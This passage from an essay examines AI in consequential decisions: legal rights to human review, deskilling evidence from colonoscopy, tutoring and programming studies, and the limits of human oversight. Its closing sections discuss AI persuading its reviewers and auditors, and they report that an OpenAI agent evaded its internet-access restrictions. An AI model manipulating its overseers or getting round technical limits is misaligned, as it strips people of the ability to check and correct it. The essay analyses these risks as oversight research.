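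Newsom had vetoed a broader version in 2025. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, quotes his complaint that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on firms using even the most innocuous tools. Newsom also feared that it would stop firms using customer ratings to reward good workers. According to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the earlier bill would have covered hiring and promotion as well as dismissal, and contractors as well as employees. The act doesn't cover hiring, so it doesn't help applicants whose letters no human reads.

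American states also disagree about medicine. Utah lets software write a first prescription for acne, but another new Californian law bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, as PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports.

Neither Article 22 nor California's act requires anyone to show that the human reviewer improves the decision. Meehl would have thought this a serious omission, since a reviewer who makes too many exceptions to the machine's judgement may make decisions worse. A legislature can answer that it is protecting people's right to be heard as well as their chance of a correct result, but then it should make sure that someone does hear them.

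### Conditions most sides could accept

People who disagree about whether AI endangers distinctively human life could still agree to let a machine make a particular kind of decision under these conditions:

1. Independent tests show that the machine makes fewer or less serious mistakes than the people it would replace, on cases like the ones it will decide and for each group it will affect.
2. People have chosen the aim and the threshold, and have stated them in words that they would be willing to defend in public.
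3. A named person or institution with real control over the system has agreed in advance to answer for its mistakes and compensate those it harms.
4. Anyone seriously affected can learn the reasons and put her case to a person who has the time, the information and the power to change the decision.
5. The institution can stop using the machine, and keeps enough people who can do the work without it.

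Someone who cares only about results can accept the first condition at once, and the others because they help to find and correct mistakes. Jonas would have insisted on the fifth. Weizenbaum would refuse to let a computer judge certain human affairs even if all five held. Sparrow's argument would still exclude weapons that choose whom to kill, unless the third condition could be met on a battlefield.

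The conditions are easy to meet when the decision is which acne cream to prescribe, since a patient who gets the wrong one can ask for another. They are much harder to meet when the decision is whether to take a child from her parents. An appeal might take two years, and by then a judge who finds that the software was wrong may hesitate to move her again.

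## Whether relying on AI weakens human skill and judgement

An institution can stop using a machine only if somebody can still do the work without it. A doctor who always follows her diagnostic system may lose the ability to diagnose without it, and her younger colleagues may never have learned how. Researchers call this deskilling. Premise (3) of the argument for the replacement claim, that what people lose is hard to recover, depends on deskilling.

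Someone who relies on AI can lose a skill, fail to learn one she otherwise would have, or keep one without using it, like a driver who can read a map but follows the satnav. The driver can go back to the map at any time, and an expert who has lost a skill can probably relearn it. But if nobody in a profession learns the skill, eventually no one will be left to teach it.

In experiments lasting an hour or a few lessons, people often learn less when AI does the work for them, but designing the AI differently can prevent this. The evidence that experienced people lose skills is mixed. Some people let chatbots make judgements for them, but nobody has measured how this affects their own judgement over several years.

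### Losing a skill

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

Four Polish centres introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. Whether doctors then had AI for an examination depended on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years'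 experience.

AI may not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres filled the free places with people from their waiting lists, who may have been less likely to have adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but the gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

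Three months is also a short time to lose a skill practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, doctors could correct the problem faster than they could regain a lost skill.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The trial measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced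 doctors did about as well at the end as at the beginning, so AI helped them while they had it but apparently had no lasting effect.

Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may fade after doctors give it up. If so, a hospital would have less reason to worry about removing its system, but doctors could still perform worse if the system failed during a working day.

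But the Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a serious loss. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. A doctor who had begun to miss only very small growths would look unchanged in its results. The less experienced doctors were also gaining practice during the trial, which could have hidden any harm from AI. Pedersen and colleagues see the same problem in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline.

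Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 of them to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less automation than usual. Their ability to read the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display and working out what to do next. If medicine is similar, surgeons may keep their manual skill for longer than their judgement about whether to operate. But the study had no earlier test of the same pilots to compare with, so nobody can be sure that they had once done better.

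The best evidence that people can improve alongside machines that outplay them comes from Go. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a program stronger than any human player to judge 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021, and found that professionals' play had improved since such machines appeared. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to these programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. It also describes a study that found younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

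Some of this improvement may come from copying. Players' moves have matched those of a strong program much more closely since one became available to the public in 2017, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. A program also scores the moves, so a player who has memorised the ones it rates highly will score well whether or not she understands them. But Scientific American reports that Shin and colleagues tested this explanation and found that memorising did not explain all of the improvement.

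Go professionals still play their matches without AI, so they can see how good they are on their own. A doctor who always works with AI may never find out how well she would do without it.

### Never acquiring a skill

The clearest evidence of harm concerns people who are still learning. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish secondary school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. The sessions covered about 15 per cent of the term's curriculum. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another could use a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third had a version of the chatbot that included advice from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

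*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) found that a plain chatbot raised pupils' scores on practice problems by 48 per cent, and one with guardrails raised them by 127 per cent. In a later exam taken without AI, pupils who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. Pupils who had used the chatbot with guardrails scored about the same as those who had practised without AI. The researchers concluded that pupils had used the plain chatbot as a "crutch".

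The guarded tutor more than doubled pupils' practice scores but had no detectable benefit on the exam. A school that judged the tutor by practice scores would have been badly misled. The trial's main weakness is that it covered one subject at one school and tested pupils soon after practice, so it doesn't show whether the gap lasted.

Adults at work can also finish a task without learning from it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks that required Trio, a software library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower. They also weren't significantly faster on average, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

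The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill that someone supervising an AI programmer most needs. People without the assistant made more mistakes during the tasks and had to find and fix them, which probably taught them how.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the people who had the assistant and sorted 24 of them by how they used it:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
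|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions and ended by handing over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Kept asking it to find or check errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

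The table suggests that asking for explanations protects learning, but can't prove that it does. The groups are very small, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway. The Turkish trial is better evidence that a chatbot's design matters, because the researchers decided who got which chatbot.

The programmers also took the quiz right after spending at most 35 minutes with Trio. Someone who used Trio at work for a month might pick up what she had missed. On the other hand, the assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which is now old. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with AI agents that do whole tasks, because their users don't even have to think about what to ask.

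Evidence over longer periods is less direct. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool that helps people reflect on their use of AI, cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem it could solve for them, and they did worse on later supervised tests of what they remembered. These students weren't assigned to use ChatGPT, and other things changed in schools after 2022, so the decline may have had other causes. But it lasted well beyond a single lesson, and neither of the two experiments could test whether effects last that long.

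AI may also change whom beginners learn from. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with junior software developers, most of whom said that learning with AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading and by trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, developers had started asking AI how to write something or which library to choose. They now asked senior colleagues about business rules and the design of whole systems. This could be an improvement, since experienced people would spend their time teaching judgement, but only if juniors who have never struggled with the details can follow them.

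### Tutors that improve learning

Other trials have found that people can learn more with AI than without it. Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, studied 194 physics students at Harvard. In one week, half learned a topic at home with an AI tutor while the others attended a class with group exercises, and the next week they swapped. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, usually in less time. The teachers had given the tutor worked solutions and told it to take students through them one step at a time.

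Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank (2025) tested a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which secondary pupils used a chatbot with a teacher's guidance. Their paper, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, reports that these pupils scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than others on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, which is a large effect for six weeks.

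Both trials have limits. The Harvard students took their tests straight after each lesson. The Nigerian comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the teachers or the additional hours. Neither trial shows that pupils would learn as much from a chatbot they could use as they liked. But both refute the idea that using AI to learn must weaken the learner.

The results are consistent if the effect depends on whether the student or the AI does the thinking. The Harvard tutor made students work through each step, while the plain chatbot in Turkey would do the work for them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) gives a similar account of earlier experiments. In those, AI often improved people's immediate work but left their later unaided ability flat or reduced, and the outcome depended heavily on how they interacted with it.

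People may still avoid the designs that teach them most. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of participants told to work without AI used it anyway.

### Not using a skill while AI is at hand

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. The researchers called the result "cognitive debt" because they thought that saving effort now weakens people's thinking later.

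We would expect most of these results from people who are doing less of the writing, and they may still be able to write just as well on their own. The claim that the effect lasts depends on a final session in which ChatGPT users had to write without it and still seemed less engaged. Only 18 of the 54 people took part in that session, as *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes, and some of those had not used ChatGPT before. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in a comment on the study, argue for a more conservative interpretation. The study is good evidence that people think less about an essay while ChatGPT writes it, but weak evidence that they become worse at writing.

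*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), based on a survey of 299 science and technology students, nevertheless raises the possibility of a cycle in which students delegate work to AI, become less able to do it and so delegate more. Older students and those with more experience of AI were not automatically more careful, which suggests that users may not grow out of the problem. But a single survey can't show whether students go through this cycle over time.

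Some people rely on AI for personal judgements and decisions as well as for essays. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, for example because the AI agreed that the government was plotting against him. They also looked for users who let the AI make their moral judgements, such as whether they were good people, or take over their personal decisions and actions. In some conversations about romance, users repeatedly asked what to say next and seemed to send the AI's messages word for word.

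To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. One version of Claude discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, and a more powerful one rated the risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The most common severe risk was to the user's view of reality, which occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). Severe risks to users' moral judgements and to their actions were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

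Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those about health, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. This pattern gives some support to Vallor's worry, because a loss of moral skill would matter most in relationships.

These rates measure risk rather than harm. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user sending a message the AI had written and later complaining "it wasn't me". They found users acting against their own values in 0.018 per cent of conversations and adopting distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent. The true rates are probably higher, because users who regret following a chatbot's advice may not tell the chatbot.

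The ratings are also rough. More than 95 per cent of them were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreement. Anthropic's models were judging Anthropic's own product. Because the researchers saw each conversation on its own, they couldn't tell whether a man who asked what to text his girlfriend had once known what to say, or was getting worse at it.

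Sharma and colleagues worry about people losing the skills they need to see their situation accurately and act on their own values. They don't regard every lost skill as a harm. Sailors who use satellite navigation can no longer steer by the stars, but they still get where they want to go. Users gave the risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than usual, so a company that trained its AI to please users could make the problem worse.

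### Loss across generations

Studies that last a few months can't show whether a profession loses a skill over several generations. Suppose each generation of doctors passes on 95 per cent of its skill at diagnosis. The first trainees would seem almost as good as their teachers, but after five generations only about 77 per cent of the skill would be left (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). To detect the decline early, researchers would have to measure a loss of 5 per cent in one generation. The Norwegian trial could not rule out a loss more than three times as large.

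Records of how people use AI don't settle whether relying on it weakens skill, even when they cover millions of users. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* argues that these records mostly show people using abilities they already have, and reveal much less about whether the next generation is acquiring them. A senior programmer who gets excellent work out of an AI may be drawing on 20 years of writing code without one.

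A better study could randomly assign 60 hospital departments that train doctors in colonoscopy to three groups of 20. In the first group, trainees would always have AI. In the second, the AI would show its findings only after the trainee had finished looking. In the third, trainees would work without AI for their first two years, but a supervisor could watch it on a separate screen so that no patient went without its help.

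Every year, without using AI, all the trainees would examine the same recorded colonoscopies, including some with growths that the AI had missed. After about ten years, some of these trainees would be teaching. The researchers would then give all the new trainees the same access to AI and test them in the same way. If those whose teachers had always had AI did worse, the most likely explanation would be that their teachers had less skill to pass on.

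Even this study would cover only two generations and one skill, and colonoscopy might be obsolete before the study ended. Psychologists could get faster but less realistic results in a laboratory by having each group of participants teach the next and letting only some groups use AI. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* addresses the related question of when people keep and pass on strategies that a machine discovered. However, a laboratory generation lasts hours, and its members don't choose careers based on whether anyone will still pay for their skills.

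## Whether human oversight keeps people in charge of decisions

Even doctors who keep all their skill may fail to control the software they supervise. Human oversight means that a person can understand, check, overrule or stop a machine's decisions. It is the usual answer to worries about handing decisions to AI, and laws that give people a right to a human decision depend on it. If oversight works, people can stay in charge while using AI that is better than they are at many tasks. Otherwise, a person's signature may only hide that the machine made the decision.

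### What an overseer has to be able to do

Suppose software reads chest X-rays and a radiologist reviews every result. The software reports a clear scan for a patient with a small tumour behind the collarbone. To correct this, the radiologist has to notice that something is wrong, which means looking at the scan as carefully as if nobody had reported on it. She also has to judge the scan better than the software did, and she needs time, which she won't have if the hospital expects her to review a scan every 30 seconds. She also needs the authority to overrule the software without fearing for her job.

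Moderate weaknesses in each of these can together leave most errors uncorrected. Say she notices 60 per cent of the software's errors and knows the right answer for 80 per cent of those. She has time to confirm 70 per cent of those answers, and feels free to overrule the software on 90 per cent of the ones she confirms. She then corrects about 30 per cent of the errors (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.30). If she has lost some of her skill through relying on the software, she will correct fewer.

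### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong. A person may miss a problem because the machine didn't report it, or act on a false report despite evidence against it. Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) describes London police who used live facial recognition and judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

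People also reject good advice. Green cites studies of American judges who often overrode software's recommendations to release defendants before trial, and so detained more people. The judges may sometimes have been right, since a judge might know of a threat to a witness that the software ignored. But judges were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score, which is harder to excuse.

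A reviewer has to get better at telling good advice from bad. If she is simply told to be more sceptical, she may reject more of both. Green reports experiments in which explanations from the software made people trust wrong recommendations more, in one study even when the explanations had nothing to do with how the system worked. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

### When people and AI do better together

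A perfect overseer would follow an AI whenever it was right and overrule it whenever it was wrong, so the two together would do at least as well as either the person or the AI alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compared real people with this standard by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's advice.

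On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. An organisation that cared only about performance would on average have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

The combination fell short by 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options, as reviewers mostly do. It was ahead by 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image, but this may be due to chance because there were only 34 such results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative tasks need an idea, which a person can supply, and then a lot of routine filling-in, which AI does well.

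It also mattered who was better at the task. Where people were better, the combination beat both of them alone, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One research team used the same design and an equally accurate AI for three tasks, including these two, which show the same pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
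| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. Someone who knows birds can see that the AI has confused two sparrows, but someone who can barely recognise a fake review has little basis for overruling the AI. This is a problem for oversight because organisations often adopt AI for tasks it does better than their staff.

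Most of the AI in those experiments was of an older kind than today's chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, made the same comparison for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found much the same pattern. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few of the experiments tested the AI by itself, and it falls to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The comparison also slightly understates how well the combination does. If a person and an AI are equally good, one of them will still score higher by luck, and the combination has to match the higher score.

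Results were better when people and AI did different parts of the task. Gains over people alone were also larger when explanations were provided, although explanations had made no significant difference in the earlier experiments. These comparisons can't establish what caused the gains, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. But dividing the work makes sense if each part goes to whoever is better at it, whereas a reviewer has to repeat the whole task and then decide whether to trust her own answer.

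### How review can add errors

Suppose the software reads 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong. The radiologist corrects 30 of these errors but also overturns 50 correct results. That leaves 120 errors (100 − 30 + 50), 20 more than the software made alone. She overturned only one in 18 of the correct results, but this added more errors than she fixed because there were nine times as many correct results as errors.

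In general, if a machine makes *e* errors in *N* cases, and a reviewer corrects a share *c* of the errors and overturns a share *w* of the correct results, the number of errors left is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + *w*(*N* − *e*)

When there are only two possible answers, human review reduces errors only if the reviewer is right more than half the times she overrules the machine. The radiologist overruled it 80 times and was right 30 times, so the review added 20 errors overall.

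Her review has a worse effect on the results as the software improves. Suppose next year's version gets only 10 scans wrong and her skill stays the same, so that she corrects the same share of its errors and wrongly overturns the same share of its correct readings. She will correct 3 errors and add 55, and the hospital will have 62 errors instead of 10.

The hospital could instead ask her to review only the 200 scans about which the software is least certain. Suppose these include 70 of its original 100 errors and 130 correct results. With the same accuracy as before, she would correct 21 errors and add about 7, leaving 86. She would also have five times as long for each scan. But this works only if the software is usually less certain when it is wrong, and nobody would review the 30 errors about which it was confident.

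Another possibility is to require a colleague's agreement before she overturns a result. If the colleague agreed with 25 of her 30 good corrections and 15 of her 50 bad ones, 90 errors would remain.

Counting errors this way treats them all as equally harmful. If the 30 errors she corrected were missed tumours, and the 50 she added only led to unnecessary second scans, most patients would want her to keep reviewing. A hospital therefore needs to know what kinds of errors its reviewers correct and add, as well as how many.

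### Oversight as an excuse

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by algorithms, some stress officials' discretion to overrule them, and some require "meaningful" oversight without defining the term. He argues that if people can't oversee the algorithms, such policies do harm by making officials and the public think flawed systems are safe to use.

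Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, software that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it told judges to use their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the software. Green objects that there is no reason to use the software if its scores aren't allowed to change any sentence, and that if they are, the court should have asked whether the software was good enough.

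Oversight can also shift blame to people with little power. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies that made the system and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation, which the chief called "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined a detective and his commanding officer. According to Green, the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

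One reply is that people can test oversight and redesign it. Green himself mentions that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's errors. He wants agencies to test whether people can oversee a system before adopting it, first with lay people and then with the professionals who would use it, and to keep monitoring those professionals afterwards. Airports do something similar when they insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage to see whether screeners notice. In a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom its officers had wrongly arrested, Detroit agreed that police would not arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone.

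This reply is convincing when the problem is that reviewers miss errors, but it doesn't help when people object to the system itself. Someone who thinks the police should not track people's faces would still object if a diligent officer ensured every match was correct. Green therefore wants agencies to justify using a system at all, in a public report that citizens or an elected body must approve. That puts responsibility on the people who choose the system, but a slow approval process also harms people if the officials it leaves in charge make more mistakes than the software would.

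### What European law requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, lending and policing. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, stop it safely, and remain aware of automation bias.

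When a system uses faces or other bodily features to identify people at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But the EU or a member state may exempt police and border authorities if it considers this requirement disproportionate, so the requirement might not protect a man in Williams's position.

Article 14 deals well with an overseer's authority to overrule a machine, but less well with the time she has for each case. It sets neither a limit on how many cases she handles nor a target for the share of errors she should catch. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk AI to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which could include time. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the act divides responsibility for reducing automation bias unevenly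 between AI suppliers and the organisations that use their systems. A supplier can warn a hospital about the bias, but radiologists who know about it may still have it, and the supplier can't stop the hospital from giving them only 30 seconds a scan.

These duties don't yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, but a week earlier an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review explains. For AI in products such as medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready.

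Systems already on the market when the duties start will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that launches a hiring system in November 2027 could keep selling it to private employers for years without meeting Article 14, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. The delay will have been worthwhile if the standards explain how suppliers can test whether overseers catch errors, rather than only calling for a warning and a stop button.

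### Machines that can talk their reviewers round

Suppose the radiologist overrules the software, and it tries to change her mind. AI is good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 written conversations. In most of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI raised it by a further 4.6 points. In another experiment, AI increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

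AI seems to have been more persuasive than the human debaters because it said more. Its replies averaged 294 words and came in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. How much listeners suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

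These listeners were members of the public discussing policy, whereas a radiologist has years of training and the scan in front of her. But knowledge gives only limited protection. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The persuasive effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. That is reassuring about people's lasting opinions, but it doesn't help a reviewer who signs her decision within minutes.

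Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that an AI with aims its makers didn't intend could sway the people who audit it. Adapting to each auditor might make this easier. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting evidence on whether messages tailored to a person are much more persuasive than generic ones. Software that worked with the same radiologist every day would have many chances to learn what convinces her.

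The hospital could limit the software to marking a place on the scan, without giving arguments. The radiologist would then have to judge what she saw there instead of a stream of reasons. This would remove the software's speed advantage, though it would still have more information than she did.

### Checking decisions and setting aims

People can usefully check a much more capable machine when its answers are easier to verify than to find, as with a sudoku. A computer can check a proof written in Lean that no mathematician could have found. A reviewer can also help when she has information the machine lacks, for instance that a patient has stopped taking her pills. But nobody can check most diagnoses or parole decisions in these ways when they are made, and as the machine improves, a reviewer of such decisions is likely to add more errors than she removes.

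The number of decisions also makes oversight difficult. For *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents sorted through 15,495 records, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. A second AI, from a different company, checked another 30. Vaccaro and colleagues call their own checks a "sanity check", and that modesty is justified. If one paper in 20 contained a mistake, a random sample of 30 would contain no mistakes about a fifth of the time (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21).

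People can also oversee a machine by deciding what it should aim at and what it must never do. A hospital board might tell a system that doses insulin to keep patients' blood sugar within a certain range, and fit the pumps so they can't deliver more than a set amount. The board's members need to know what they want for the patients and be able to count how many collapse, but they don't need to be able to calculate a better dose than the system.

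This kind of oversight can still work when a gap in ability makes checking single decisions useless, but only if the board gets its figures from somebody other than the system. Otherwise, it would be trusting the system to report its own failures. The limits on the system must also hold. A pump that physically can't deliver a fatal dose is safe whatever its software does, while an instruction not to deliver one works only if the software follows it. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent evaded restrictions on its internet access, which showed that AI can get round even technical limits.

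Setting aims also depends on somebody looking at individual cases. A council might tell an AI system to shorten its housing waiting list, and be pleased with the figures until a clerk reads the files and finds the system has been removing people who failed to answer a letter. The clerk may be worse than the system at predicting who needs a flat, but she reads the files to check whether the council set the right aim, and a few dozen a month may be enough for that.

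The council could still lose control if it asked the system what to aim for next. The system's draft might come with 40 reasons, most of them good, and the councillors might approve it because they couldn't rebut them. But unlike the radiologist, who has to decide about a scan that morning, they can protect themselves by taking three months over a housing policy, asking a rival system to criticize the draft, and talking to the people who didn't answer the letter.
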